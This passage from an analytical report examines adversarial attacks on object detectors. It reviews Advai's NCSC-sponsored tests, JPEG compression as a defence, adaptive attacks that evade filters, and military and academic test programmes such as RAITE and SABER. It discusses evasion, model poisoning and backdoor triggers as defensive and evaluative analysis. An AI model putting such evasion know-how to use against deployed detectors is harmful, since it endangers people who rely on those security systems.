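Carruthers supports the ranking with a chart in which YOLOv5 scores much lower under attack than DETR. Without the clean scores, a reader also can't tell how much of that difference is due to the attack. For example, if one detector fell from 50% to 20% and another from 30% to 18%, the second would score lower under attack but would have kept 60% of its original score, compared with 40% for the first.

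A similar experiment would require few resources. HEART Library's *How To Apply JPEG Compression Defense*, a tutorial for people who test detectors, attacks a detector on the VisDrone image set with projected gradient descent and compares JPEG compression at a high and a low quality setting, all in less than three minutes. A full test of five models would take longer, but at least the three that Carruthers names can be downloaded publicly.

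### Is DETR really the most robust?

Another experiment gave the same order. When researchers ran EBAD with each detector as its own surrogate, DETR lost the least, Faster R-CNN lost more, and both versions of YOLOv3 lost the most. YOLOv3 is the closest match to YOLOv5 in these comparisons.

However, AFOG, a stronger attack that also uses DETR's own gradients, removed about nine tenths of the model's score. Attacks transferred from another model can also reverse the ranking of detectors. In the benchmark by Winter and colleagues, an OSFD perturbation made on Mask R-CNN did more damage to DETR than to YOLOv3.

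Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, show how much the choice of algorithm matters. They attacked four versions of DETR with full access to each model. These are their results on COCO for the version with a ResNet-50 backbone, with the budget converted to steps on the scale from 0 to 255:

| Attack | Largest change to a pixel value | Average precision |
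|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 42.0% |
| Single gradient step | 7.65 | 32.7% |
| Single gradient step | 12.75 | 29.3% |
| Single gradient step | 25.5 | 18.8% |
| Ten gradient steps | 10 | 9.5% |

The ten-step attack did roughly three times as much damage as single-step attacks of similar size. It also left DETR with half the score it had after a single-step attack with two and a half times the budget. If Advai used a single-step attack, DETR's resilience may be a poor guide to how it would fare against a better one.

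The experiments by Nazeri and colleagues also don't establish their conclusion that DETR is about as vulnerable as convolutional detectors. They computed perturbations only from DETR's gradients, and then tried them on Faster R-CNN. A fair comparison would also need perturbations computed from Faster R-CNN's gradients. They tested no YOLO model, so DETR could be easy to break and still be harder to break than YOLOv5 at a budget of 1%.

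The attacker's aim can also change the ranking. Yahn and colleagues tested AlignDETR, a descendant of DETR. Under the general version of AFOG, AlignDETR scored 18.1% and DETR 4.1%. Under the version that creates false objects, AlignDETR scored 1.4% and DETR 9.8%. A test with only one of these attacks would have put the wrong model first for anyone worried about the other. Carruthers doesn't report whether Advai tried to make the detectors miss objects, mislabel them or detect objects that weren't there, although his opening examples are a car and a person that a detector no longer recognises.

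DETR's good result could also come from the way Advai prepared the pictures. Resizing undid most of AFOG's effect on DETR in the tests by Winter and colleagues. If Advai perturbed the original files without allowing for each detector's resizing, the ranking may partly reflect how much each detector resized the pictures.

YOLOv5's poor result is more informative than DETR's good one. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and a better attack could only do more damage, whereas a model that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to another. Operators can therefore conclude that YOLOv5 is not safe against small perturbations, but not that switching to DETR would improve security.

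### Can an attacker allow for compression?

Carruthers considers JPEG compression a promising defence because an attacker can't easily include it in the differentiable pipeline that produces the perturbation, unlike rotation or a shift in position. This reasoning was out of date by April 2024, since Athalye and colleagues had published a way around such filters in 2018, and Shin and Song had built attacks that survived JPEG compression.

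The account gives no result for an attack that took compression into account, so the recovery it reports seems to apply to attackers who don't know about the filter. The result is still useful to an operator worried about people who copy published attacks, but it doesn't support the reason Carruthers gives for expecting the defence to last.

The 1% budget also makes compression a more effective defence. At JPEG quality 50, rounding usually removes the finest checkerboard pattern when pixels change by 2.55 steps, but the pattern can just survive when they change by 8.

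An attacker who knows about the filter still has an option within Advai's budget, because an even change in brightness across a whole block can survive compression. The attacker would have to use broader patterns instead of fine detail, which may do less damage. Measuring any reduction would require a test with an adaptive attack.

The warning about closed-box attackers is right, but they are less distinct from gradient-based attackers than Carruthers suggests. Many closed-box attackers compute gradients on a surrogate model and hope that the perturbation transfers to the target. If they ignore JPEG compression, it may remove the perturbation just as it removes a white-box one. An attacker who instead sends pictures to the complete system sees only what the detector reports after compression. The search then keeps the changes that survive compression, even if the attacker doesn't know that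 the system compresses the pictures.

Winter and colleagues consider JPEG compression an incomplete defence that needs to be combined with others. The HEART Library tutorial similarly warns that the underlying model can still be vulnerable.

### The comparison alarm and its cut-off

Advai's evidence that the alarm works is an animated chart. It shows that as the cut-off removes the pictures whose compressed and uncompressed results differ most, the mAP on the remaining pictures rises.

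This is almost bound to happen. Suppose a detector scores 10, 10, 20, 50 and 60 on five attacked pictures, and compression raises the scores to 60, 50, 50, 55 and 62. The average before compression is 30. A cut-off of 25 points removes the first three pictures, and the average of the two that remain is 55. The detector hasn't become any better at finding objects. The cut-off has removed the pictures on which it did worst. (mAP isn't a simple average over pictures, but removing the worst failures would normally raise it as well.)

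The rise shows that the difference identifies the pictures that the attack damaged most, as an alarm should. But according to the caption, the chart compares compressed and uncompressed adversarial images. An alarm also must not go off on clean pictures, and Carruthers gives no figures for that. If attacks are rare, even a false alarm rate of 1% would produce far more false alarms than real ones.

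The chart's cut-off is also difficult to apply to a live camera. The caption defines it by the difference in performance, and measuring performance requires the correct boxes, which are available for COCO images but not for live footage. Elsewhere Carruthers describes comparing the detector's predictions, which doesn't require correct boxes, but then the operator has to define what counts as a difference. The same cut-off may not work equally well for both measures.

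If the alarm rejects every frame during an attack, the operator knows that something is wrong but still can't see what is in front of the camera. That may be enough for an attacker who only wants to get past the camera, unless someone responds quickly.

If used to clean training data, the alarm would catch pictures that already fool an existing detector. It probably wouldn't catch most backdoor triggers, because a patch of one colour survives compression well and a detector that hasn't yet learned the trigger shouldn't react to it. The alarm might also discard clean pictures of small or distant objects, which compression blurs most, leaving the new detector fewer to learn from.

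Attackers have beaten another kind of consistency check. Winter and colleagues describe SCEME (2020), which flags objects that don't fit their surroundings. They also describe ADC (2022), an attack that fools the detector while keeping the scene consistent enough to pass such checks. Shin and Song's attack on a classifier would also have evaded an alarm like Advai's on most pictures, because it produced the same wrong label with and without compression.

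### From public models to a working system

In Advai's test, the attacker has the model and can change the picture after the camera takes it. Van Lier and colleagues call this kind of perfect-knowledge attack a worst case, in which the adversary has fully compromised the system. A change of 2.5 steps is also far too faint to print and put in front of a camera. The test therefore has little bearing on attacks that use patterned clothing or stickers on road signs.

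It applies most directly to an operator who runs an unmodified public model and accepts image files from outside, such as a website that checks uploaded photographs. An attacker can download the same model, use it to compute the perturbation, and upload the altered image. Web services often compress uploads, so an attacker would probably plan for JPEG compression.

Most operators train a public model further on their own images. This changes the weights, and TOG's poor transfer between two implementations of YOLOv3 suggests that the change could make some attacks less effective. But Nazeri and colleagues found fairly strong transfer between retrained models. They trained DETR and Faster R-CNN further on KITTI, a set of street scenes for research on self-driving cars, and attacked DETR with ten gradient steps. DETR's average precision fell by 33.4 points. The same perturbations lowered Faster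 R-CNN's by about 26 points, a transfer rate of 77.6%. Faster R-CNN had started at 55.3%, so it lost nearly half its score to an attack computed on a model with a completely different design. On COCO the transfer rate was 54.8%.

Nazeri and colleagues suggest that the stronger transfer may be related to Faster R-CNN's high accuracy on KITTI. Training both models on the same street scenes may also have contributed. An outside attacker usually won't have a private system's training images, so transfer could be weaker in practice. Nazeri and colleagues also used a budget about four times Advai's.

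Besides detecting objects, a deployed system may track them from frame to frame, combine the camera with radar, or send doubtful cases to a person. Advai tested detectors on single pictures, so its results don't show whether a detector's mistake would lead the whole system to a wrong decision.

### What the NCSC did, and what Advai sells

Advai calls the test a collaborative effort with the NCSC in the title of its account. In the text, Carruthers credits the NCSC with sponsorship and strategic oversight, but doesn't give the amount of money or explain what the oversight involved. There is no public evidence that NCSC staff ran any of the attacks, checked the scores or endorsed JPEG as a defence. The sponsorship itself is known only from Advai, though the firm is unlikely to have invented a connection with a government agency it wants work from.

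The NCSC's own guidance is more cautious about defences than Advai's account. Its *Principles for the security of machine learning* warns that many defences from academic research may be imperfect or untested outside it, and advises engineers and managers to assess the specific threats to their system. A separate NCSC paper, summarised in Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*, describes the protections designed specifically for machine learning as not yet mature or widely deployed. Both documents are consistent with Advai's finding that JPEG compression removed its perturbations, but neither supports relying on compression alone.

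Advai has a commercial interest in the conclusion that organisations need regular red-teaming. It offers stress testing and red-teaming of AI on the UK government's Digital Marketplace, where public bodies look for suppliers, and claims that there are "no known market equivalents". OECD's *Advai assurance of computer vision AI in the security industry* describes a similar service for companies that use cameras for security, with a new assessment whenever the client updates the model or adds data. *Breaking AI to Make it Better*, a 2025 case study by DASA, a UK defence innovation funder that has backed Advai, says the firm's products include live monitoring for vulnerabilities and that it aims to become the biggest company in AI assurance.

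Advai's commercial interest doesn't make the results wrong. Researchers with no product to sell have repeatedly shown that small perturbations defeat undefended detectors, and the defence Advai recommends is free and available to everyone. The commercial interest matters more for claims that nobody else can check, such as how well compression restored performance and how reliably the alarm worked.

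## Who sponsors, runs and supplies the models for joint tests

The NCSC sponsored the test of five detectors, Advai ran it, and the models were open-source. In other joint tests, a sponsor may supply a military vehicle for a hired team to attack, or invite firms to bring their own detectors and cover their own costs. The arrangement affects how realistic a test is, how much the testers can learn about the model, and whether outsiders can check the results.

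### Cyber-security agencies and defence bodies

The NCSC helps companies and public bodies protect their computer systems, so it has good reason to publicise a weakness in a detector that many of them might use. Most other sponsors of these tests are defence bodies, which want their own drones and cameras to withstand attacks but also want to defeat the enemy's.

In 2020 the UK's Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA) began paying Advai to develop both attacks and defences for computer vision and language software. Advai then worked on printed patches with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the Ministry of Defence. According to DASA, Advai's chief executive, David Sully, says such a patch could make a drone's software mistake a van for a tree or miss a vehicle entirely.

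By April 2025 Advai was finishing a second phase of this work, directly with Dstl. Sully says the firm can design the patterns with or without knowledge of the target model, and can make them resemble existing patterns to be less conspicuous. If so, it has made progress on two hard problems, because physical attacks often work poorly on models they weren't designed for and most patches are easy to spot. But DASA gives no success rates, distances or names of detectors. The patches that RAND tested on a Jeep stopped working as the drone climbed, and DASA's account doesn't show whether Advai's patterns have the same limit.

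Dstl has a reason to withhold such details, since an enemy who obtains a working pattern can train a detector to recognise it. Retraining worked against the metal reflectors in RAND's radar test. Dstl could therefore lose a useful tool by publishing a patch, a risk the NCSC doesn't face when it reveals that YOLOv5 is fragile.

Both kinds of public body belong to the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), which the UK government announced at a NATO conference in November 2024. Government Technology's *New Laboratory for AI Security Research* names partners including the NCSC, its parent GCHQ, Dstl, the AI Safety Institute, the Foreign Office and the science department. The partners outside government include the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and Plexal, a London innovation company. The government put in an initial £8.22 million and invited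 industry to add to it.

Horton (2024) describes the roles of four organisations in *Laboratory for AI Security Research to drive innovation in UK national*. Oxford is training a first group of ten doctoral students and studying risks in AI supply chains. The Turing Institute studies weaknesses in models and ways to detect interference with them. Queen's provides a workshop where firms and academics can develop security technology together, and Plexal brings in companies and helps turn research into products.

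LASR has so far published little that would help someone who runs a detector. In March 2026 LASR's *Research powering real-world secure AI deployment* listed three subjects: AI supply chains, AI agents, and the computers and networks that AI runs on. The first matters for detectors because it covers hidden risks in pre-trained models, which many operators start from. But the page had no results on vision systems. In May 2026 LASR's home page still had placeholder text instead of descriptions of doctoral projects.

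The researchers may have done work on vision that doesn't appear on the unfinished website. Those at the universities may publish papers that the site doesn't list, and the partners committed to sharing results only where appropriate. The news article *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security* (2024) described the official launch announcement as somewhat vague.

### Public models and shared tools

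Defence money doesn't have to lead to secrecy. The US agency DARPA gave away much of the work from GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), its programme on defences against adversarial attacks. In December 2021 DARPA (2021) announced a public collection made by researchers at IBM, Google, the technology firm Two Six, the non-profit MITRE and the University of Chicago:

- Armory, a virtual testbed that runs known attacks against a defence in set scenarios, which researchers can alter.
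- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an existing software library of attacks and defences that GARD's researchers extended and that Armory relies on.
- APRICOT, the set of photographs of printed patches in real places.
- Google's Self-Study collection, a set of defences that Google knows to be broken, on which researchers can practise finding the faults.

Bruce Draper, who managed the programme, compared this approach to cryptography, where researchers publish their methods so that others can try to break them. However, a detector has no equivalent of the secret key that keeps a good cipher secure when everyone knows how it works. A cipher's owner can change the key, but removing a weakness from a detector may require retraining it. Openness still suited GARD, since its tools test defences and mostly use attacks that researchers already know about.

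The tools were still in use more than four years after DARPA's announcement, when the 2026 comparison of YOLO11m and RT-DETR-50 used APRICOT. But both detectors are newer than the patches in APRICOT's photographs, so nobody could have designed those patches to fool them. A fixed set of pictures gradually becomes a test of old attacks. A testbed can compute new perturbations against each model, but only with the methods someone has added to it.

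The European Union has also paid for open work through its defence budget. According to the European Defence Fund's *FaRADAI* (2022), the FaRADAI project was to last 42 months and cost €18.5 million, all of it EU money. Its 35 members come from 13 countries and include the arms manufacturers Thales, Leonardo and Rheinmetall, as well as research organisations such as CEA and TNO.

FaRADAI is mainly about "frugal" learning, meaning systems that adapt to new surroundings at a reasonable cost and without expert developers, so most of that money isn't for attacking detectors. Indra, a Spanish company in the project, lists detecting and tracking targets among the project's uses. Indra's own tasks include producing synthetic training data and making AI more robust.

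FaRADAI and a French state grant supported CEA's public benchmark of attacks on seven detectors, which Winter and colleagues carried out. They used public models and images, so they had no military secrets to protect. An arms manufacturer could run the same attacks privately on a detector it is developing.

### Detectors on a test range

The US Navy laboratory NSWC Crane started an annual Robust AI Test Event (RAITE) in 2023 to test systems while they run, because a score on public images doesn't show how a security camera will perform when people are trying to get past it. Blue teams operate the detectors, red teams attack them, and purple teams collect the measurements.

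Gray (2023), in *NSWC Crane hosts first Robust Artificial Intelligence Test Event at Muscatatuck Training*, describes the first event, which brought nearly 50 people from the Navy, DARPA, Two Six and three universities to a training centre in Indiana for four days. In the fictional scenario, intruders tried to enter a company's headquarters unnoticed. Blue teams tried to track them, and red teams tried to disrupt the tracking.

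Tim Kelley, who helped lead the event, said that developers test AI systems under their own assumptions, so many weaknesses stay unknown until deployment. People who don't share those assumptions may find the weaknesses sooner. The red teams could also see the result of an attack, create a new one and try it immediately. Many of the tests of JPEG compression did not include an attacker who adapted in this way.

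Two Defense Department offices co-sponsored the second event, in October 2024. Gray (2024) reports in *NSWC Crane looks to expand its AI efforts through annual RAITE* that the event went beyond computer vision to multi-sensor systems, critical infrastructure, and robots in the air, on land and on water.

NSWC Crane's *Robust Artificial Intelligence Test Event (RAITE) 2025* (2025) sets out six scenarios, including one on security cameras. The organisers provide the camera system, and blue teams run their own or open-source detectors on it to follow people through a building. Red teams may attack the cameras' software or change the scene, as long as they can undo what they do. Their access ranges from white-box to black-box.

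NSWC Crane bars both sides from post-processing during the event. This rules out many digital attacks as published because they are too slow for live video. A red team would need a pattern computed beforehand or a simpler method.

Another scenario covers tampering with the model itself. A blue team uploads a vision or language model to a shared Navy folder, a red team poisons it, and the blue team downloads it and runs it at the event. Unlike the victim of a real backdoor, the operators know that someone has had the chance to alter the model.

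The Navy doesn't reimburse participants, but universities can use the event to train students, and firms can use it to test or promote a product. ObjectSecurity, for example, announced that it would defend the cameras in the 2025 scenario with its FortiLayer software.

### Attacking a whole vehicle

RAITE is unclassified, so participants can't bring secret systems or methods. DARPA's SABER programme, which invited proposals in 2025, has no such limit. It aims to build a team that can attack AI-controlled ground vehicles and drones that the US military might deploy within one to three years. According to DARPA's *SABER*, nobody has yet demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings, and the risks to battlefield systems are largely unknown.

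According to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the SABER team plans for four months, spends nine months on exercises with ground vehicles, then repeats them with drones. It uses the remaining time to write up its tactics. Its partners include the Pentagon's operational test office, US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency.

According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), some contractors develop attacks, one contractor combines them into a toolkit, and a government team uses the toolkit in exercises of at least seven days. The contractors get general information about the vehicle in advance, but DARPA will vary how much they know. It plans to compare white-box, grey-box and black-box access with a fourth level, "hidden-box", which is presumably even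 more restrictive. Measuring how much an attacker gains from knowing the model requires tests at more than one level of access.

DARPA also requires the team to gain access to the vehicle as part of the attack, for example by hacking a sensor to corrupt its images or by placing a patch in the scene. SABER could therefore provide evidence on how easily an attacker can alter a military system's images. TNO's researchers thought such tampering was unlikely.

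Fooling one camera may also not be enough, because the ground vehicles are likely to have thermal cameras, lidar and radar as well. The contractors therefore have to consider effects on more than one sensor. DARPA will judge an attack by how much it degrades the vehicle and the decisions of the person supervising it, and will also consider how much computing the attack needs. Judging the supervisor's decisions and the vehicle's performance shows whether a detector's error leads to a wrong decision, which Advai could not learn from single pictures.

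SABER doesn't pay anyone to develop defences. The attackers will share what they learn with the vehicles' operators, but fixing the weaknesses is outside the programme. Outsiders may learn little about the results, because participants in the exercises need SECRET clearance, the lead contractors must already be able to store secret data, and DARPA has to approve any paper before publication.

Singapore's Ministry of Defence has organised a platform for testing self-driving vehicles' perception systems. *Advancing Trustworthy and Responsible AI* (Zhang, 2025), a set of slides from the state research agency A*STAR, reports that the platform has at least 19 attacks, 13 defences, 14 models and six datasets. It also includes physical tests at a national centre. In one example, a fake person makes a car slow down or brake on a bridge. In another, someone carries a patch over a pedestrian crossing,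 and the car's software misjudges distances.

The fake person is notable because neither RAND nor the researchers who drove four production cars past altered signs tested attacks that add false objects. The example suggests that such an attack can affect a moving car, but Zhang gives no success rates and doesn't say how fast the car was going or how many times the attack failed.

### A captured laptop and a confidential client

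An object detector was also the target in Defence Cyber Marvel 2024, a military training competition that the Army Cyber Association organised in the UK. Participants worked with AI models supposedly found on an enemy's laptop, and learned how to make an object detector fail and how to prevent this. Capturing a laptop with the model on it gives white-box access, and is one of the ways TNO's researchers thought a secret model might leak.

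Advai provided the examiners. Carruthers (2024), in *Advai enlisted to teach Army Adversarial AI*, reports more than 1,000 participants from organisations including the Metropolitan Police, the US Army and South Korea's armed forces. He doesn't say how many of them worked on the detector or how well they did. The exercise was meant to train people, so it can't be used to judge the detector.

Advai does similar work for private clients, who supply the model. The OECD's *Advai* describes an assessment for the security industry without naming a client. Advai examines the training data, the model and the interfaces that connect it to other software. It first alters pictures in ways that could occur naturally, such as by adding fog or camera noise or changing the light, and may suggest synthetic training pictures for conditions the model handles badly. It also computes adversarial perturbations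 and repeats the checks after deployment.

The firm argues that adversarial perturbations also reliably measure robustness to natural changes. One reason to doubt this is that, in the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, the detector that did worst under white-box attack did best under random noise. Random noise differs from natural changes such as fog, so this result isn't conclusive, but a client should ask for separate results for the weather and lighting at its own sites.

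Advai acknowledges that the service can't cover every attack, that making a detector more resistant may reduce its accuracy, and that its recommendations may require more computing power. But it publishes no scores from before or after the work, so a prospective client can't tell how much the assessment improved any detector.

### The arrangements side by side

| Arrangement | Who pays | Target | Testers' access | Who sees the results |
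|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-detector test | NCSC, as sponsor | Open-source detectors | White-box | Public gets a general account |
| Advai's patches | DASA, then Dstl | Not public | White-box and black-box | Public gets only general claims |
| GARD tools | DARPA | Whatever model the user chooses | Up to the user | Public gets the tools |
| CEA benchmark | EU and French state | Public detectors | White-box, grey-box and transfer | Public gets a full paper |
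| RAITE 2025 cameras | Participants cover their own costs | Blue teams' own or open-source detectors | White-box to black-box | Participants, with limits on some publications |
| SABER | DARPA | Military ground vehicles and drones | Four levels | Cleared participants |
| Singapore platform | Not stated (the defence ministry organises it) | At least 14 models | Not public | Public gets totals and examples |
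| Defence Cyber Marvel | Not public | Detector on a fictional enemy's laptop | The model itself | Participants |
| Private assessment | Presumably the client | Client's own detector | Data, model and interfaces | Client |

The public usually learns less about a test when its target is closer to a system in daily use. RAITE is a partial exception because participants attack cameras and robots while they are running, and one team has described its recordings in detail.

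### Benefits for the sponsor and the firm

The main advantage of a joint test over an independent one is access to the model. The researchers who tested four production cars couldn't examine the detectors to find out why most of the attacks failed. With a manufacturer's help, they could have learned whether the detector resisted the attack or later software corrected its error. The manufacturer would then know which part of the system to keep in its next design.

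A sponsor also gets expertise it may not have in-house. Each side at RAITE needed people who understood the detector, its cameras and the attacks. A student participant said the event revealed faults that the models' training hadn't accounted for. The firm or university gets a realistic place to run tests, since few could otherwise fill a building with cameras and have trained people try to break in.

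These benefits don't require much secrecy or a large budget. RAITE gives red teams some white-box access at an unclassified event, and participants cover their own costs. SABER's secrecy, however, also lets contractors attack vehicles whose weaknesses the US military would never discuss in public.

### Who chooses the attack and keeps the score

In the NCSC-sponsored test, Advai chose the attack, proposed the defence and reported how well the defence worked. Nothing suggests that Advai was dishonest, but a firm in that position can make its own defence look good by choosing a weak attack. At RAITE, a blue team that sells a defence doesn't choose the attacks, and a purple team collects the data, so ObjectSecurity has less control over how FortiLayer is tested there than it would in its own tests.

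The funder may have an interest in a good result too. DASA presents Advai as proof that its early investment paid off, and its account rests largely on statements by the firm's chief executive. The account mentions that Advai demonstrated its technology to the Defence Secretary and the Chancellor in March 2025, but not what the technology did. The demonstration therefore isn't evidence about error rates, though ministers' attention may help a firm win contracts.

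Expertise is also concentrated in a few organisations. Advai has worked for the NCSC, DASA, Dstl and the organisers of the army exercise, and has contributed to an AI security framework at the Alan Turing Institute. In the US, Two Six took part in both GARD and the first RAITE, and MITRE helped build GARD's tools and drove some of the robots at the second RAITE. This overlap lets people carry knowledge from one project to the next. But if the same few firms design most of the tests, they may come to share the kind of assumptions that Kelley wants outsiders to challenge.

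### Whether anyone else can repeat the test

Outsiders have already exposed serious errors in this field by repeating tests. The inventors of a supposedly robust detector had published its code and weights, which allowed Li and colleagues to show that it had almost no protection. If CEA had shown its benchmark only to its sponsor, fewer people could have noticed the probable copying error in its results.

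The most detailed public record from RAITE comes from the University of Florida's blue team. Its repository, abubake's *RAITE Object detection evaluator*, describes 119,457 images from three days of the 2024 event, when the team tried to detect drones and ground robots during 51 attacks. The data include the video, the detectors' bounding boxes and the detectors themselves (two versions of Faster R-CNN and one of YOLOv11). Another team with the data could rerun these detectors or try a newer one on the same images.

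The number of pictures overstates the size of the test because neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical. The number of attacks, 51, is a better measure. These cover only 20 kinds of attack, so many kinds have probably been tried just two or three times. About 70% of the pictures come from the third day, so an average over all the pictures would mostly describe that day.

The team lists several attacks that needed no gradients: smoke, a laser, cotton balls and a blanket over a robot. A guard would also want to know about these, because anyone can try them without a copy of the detector. But an operator can't learn much about computed patterns from a low score under a blanket, and averaging the two kinds of attack would hide the difference.

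Practical obstacles make the data harder to reuse. Some of the Faster R-CNN boxes have no label, and the team recorded radar data but didn't use them for detection during the event. The repository lists where to host the test pictures as an open question. Anyone who wants to repeat the analysis may therefore have to ask the team for help.

Recorded attacks also can't be adapted to a new detector during a test. If a newer model does well on the Florida pictures, it has withstood attacks aimed at the team's old models. A red team that could see the new model's results might find another way to fool it, but the model would have to be tested at the next event.

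Sponsors who need to keep an attack secret could still publish more about the test. Dstl could report how far away the camera was, how many vehicles the detector found with and without the patch, and whether Advai had used that detector to design the patch, all without releasing the patch itself. DARPA could report how much white-box access improved the attacks on SABER's vehicles without saying which attacks worked. Outsiders couldn't repeat the tests from this information, but they could compare the results with those from public models.

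## What happens to the findings

There is a routine for dealing with flaws in ordinary software. Whoever finds a flaw tells the vendor, the vendor writes a patch, and a public notice lists the flaw with an identifying number and a severity score. Operators then check whether they run the affected version and, if so, install the update.

A detector that fails on slightly altered pictures fits this routine badly, and the failure may not even count as a flaw. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) uses a definition from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US organisation that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. Under that definition, a vulnerability is anything that lets someone break a system's security policy, written or unwritten. Every detector misses some objects even without an attack, so a missed person doesn't by itself break a policy. A patterned shirt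 that hides a thief from a shop's camera exposes a vulnerability if the shop expects that nobody can choose to be invisible to the camera, but not if it only expects the camera to find most visitors.

### A notice without a product

On 19 March 2020, CERT/CC gave this kind of weakness a number, VU#425163. Its note covers neural networks that classify inputs and are trained by gradient descent, the standard method. CERT/CC attributes the weakness to the algorithm and concludes that an attacker who can interact with such a system can always fool it. In the cases CERT/CC knew of, attacks took from seconds to weeks on ordinary computers.

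In the formal version, the attacker can get any label they choose with a perturbation smaller than ε. The note calls ε "arbitrary", which is too strong if taken literally. A network's scores change continuously with the pixel values, so if the top label leads by a clear margin, a small enough change can't overturn it. In experiments on undefended detectors, a change of 8 steps out of 255 in pixel values was usually enough to overcome that margin.

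The formula also has no term for bounding boxes, because it describes a classifier. The warning still applies to detectors, since they too learn by gradient descent and attacks on them use the same gradients.

| Part of the notice | Usual content | VU#425163 |
|---|---|---|
| Affected products | Names and versions | None |
| Vendors notified | A list, with their replies | None |
| Severity score | A number from 0 to 10 | 0, with its components blank |
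| Solution | A patch or a workaround | No specific practical solution known |

The weakness may be harmful despite its severity score of 0. Scores in the CVSS system are based on how an attacker reaches the system and how much damage follows, and both depend on the product. CERT/CC's examples include software that transcribes speech wrongly, face recognition fooled by special spectacle frames, and a Tesla that changed lanes on a closed course because of stickers on the road. No single score could cover all three. But an operator who sorts notices by severity will find this one at the bottom of the list.

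CERT/CC recommends adversarial training, which it calls the only well-tested defence, along with tests against known attacks and the layers of protection that any software needs. It warns that adversarial training doesn't guarantee safety. It also rejects defences that preprocess the input or hide the gradient, because they fail against an attacker who knows about them. Four years later, Advai gave a favourable account of JPEG compression, which is a form of preprocessing.

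CERT/CC last revised the note in June 2020. Testers can cite it when a vendor dismisses the problem as a laboratory curiosity, but it doesn't identify which products need fixing, and no vendor can resolve the problem by releasing an update.

### Why a new model doesn't settle the matter

Suppose a tester finds that YOLOv5 misses people when an image is slightly perturbed, and tells its developers. They could train a more robust version, but it would probably be less accurate on unaltered images and would stop only some attacks, so some users would reasonably refuse the update.

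Operators who want the updated public model may not be able to install it directly. Many operators have trained the old version further on their own images, so they would have to repeat that training and their tests with the new weights. The NCSC's *Machine learning principles* advises treating a retrained model as a new one, because it may give quite different results, particularly on inputs that the old model could barely handle.

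It is also hard to find out who is affected. An operator can check a software library by its version number, but a detector's shared parent model shows only that an attack might carry over. In the CEA experiments, further training on clean pictures seems to have weakened EBAD but hardly affected OSFD, so an operator would have to run both attacks to know whether they work. Outsiders can't list the affected products either because, as CERT/CC points out, vendors don't usually disclose which algorithms they use.

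Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance* quotes the principle that software security relies on understanding how a component works. A programmer can point to a faulty line of code and explain why the patch corrects it, but nobody can do this with a detector's millions of weights. The main evidence that a repair worked therefore comes from attacking the detector again.

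Narrower findings fit the routine much better. In the tests of four production cars, two altered stop signs fooled the same car on every run. That result concerns one product, and the manufacturer could check a fix by driving the car past the same two signs. A new pattern might still fool the car after the fix, but the manufacturer would have removed a failure that someone can reproduce with a few stickers.

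### Planning for a detector that fails

The NCSC's principles are based on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. Roke, a British technology firm, developed the principles from its research into how the attacks work and listed the attacks relevant to each principle. It then tried the principles on its own projects, including one that trained AI to recognise cancerous growths in CT scans. The current edition covers a system from design to retirement and is explicitly not a checklist or a way to grade systems.

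Under Principle 1.2, designers should work out what would happen if the model's error rate suddenly rose and how they would notice. NCSC warns that they can't rely on the model itself to alert them and suggests controls outside the model, such as simple if-then rules.

A warehouse might use a detector that raises an alarm when a person appears at night. The system could add a rule that alerts a guard whenever a door opens and the detector finds nobody within ten seconds. A patterned shirt that hides an intruder from the detector can't defeat this rule, because opening the door still triggers it, but an intruder can avoid it by climbing through a window.

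The operator could also have a guard walk past the camera every night to test the alarm. That would expose a pattern planted in the video stream to hide everyone, like the one TNO's researchers computed for military vehicles, but not a shirt that hides only its wearer. The two attacks cause the same failure but need different checks, which is a good reason to write the threats down before choosing a defence.

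### How much secrecy is worth

Under Principle 1.3, operators should limit what an adversary can learn. Its main example, which applies directly to detectors, is that revealing which open-source model a product started from makes the product easier to attack, because an attacker can download the same model and use it as a surrogate.

OSFD's success against the retrained YOLOv3 supports the warning. But hiding a detector's parent model doesn't always protect it much. OSFD did almost as much damage to DETR when the surrogate had a different backbone as when it had the same one. Using a different backbone reduced the damage to DINO more.

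Principle 3.1 extends the advice to how a system prepares its inputs and reports its outputs. Knowing what size a detector resizes its images to can matter a great deal to an attacker, as it did in AFOG's attack on DETR. But a public model usually comes with a standard input size, and an attacker can train a perturbation on several sizes at once.

The NCSC also suggests giving ordinary users no more detail than they need. A security guard needs to see a box around an intruder, but not the detector's score of 0.73. The NCSC acknowledges that attacks using only the final output are still possible, though harder.

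Principle 3.2 adds monitoring, because many attacks send far more queries than a normal user would. An operator can slow down or investigate anyone who sends that many. Monitoring does not help against an attacker who computes the attack on a surrogate model and submits a single picture.

### Testing and cleaning inputs

Under the NCSC's principle 1.4, developers should analyse a model's weaknesses throughout development and hold a formal security review before release. The NCSC doesn't expect every organisation to employ a red team, but it recommends that developers at least think like an attacker regularly and whenever they make an important design decision. It also lists automated tools, including those from DARPA's GARD programme, that run known attacks against a model.

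Automated tests help catch a new version that is weaker than the last. If a team updates its detector every month and its score under the same attack drops from 30% to 12%, the team knows something has changed for the worse, even if the attack is old. A steady score of 30% is much less informative, because the team may not have tried the attack that would reduce it to 2%. The NCSC leaves the choice of attack, the budget and the acceptable score to the developer.

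The NCSC uses a detector as its example in principle 4.2, which covers cleaning inputs. An attacker makes tiny changes to a picture, and simple JPEG compression could "in some cases" stop the attack from working. Advai tested the same combination of attack and defence.

This advice seems to contradict CERT/CC's because the two organisations have different attackers in mind. CERT/CC's objection concerns attackers who allow for compression, which can still stop those who don't. The NCSC does add that adversaries may find ways around filters, which then need updating. The advice would be clearer if it stated this limit next to the example, since a hurried engineer may install compression and consider the job done.

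Two other checks suggested under 4.2 are weak against these attacks. One is to monitor average pixel values, which would catch a covered lens but not a carefully computed perturbation. If a perturbation raises half the values by 8 steps and lowers the other half by 8, the average stays the same.

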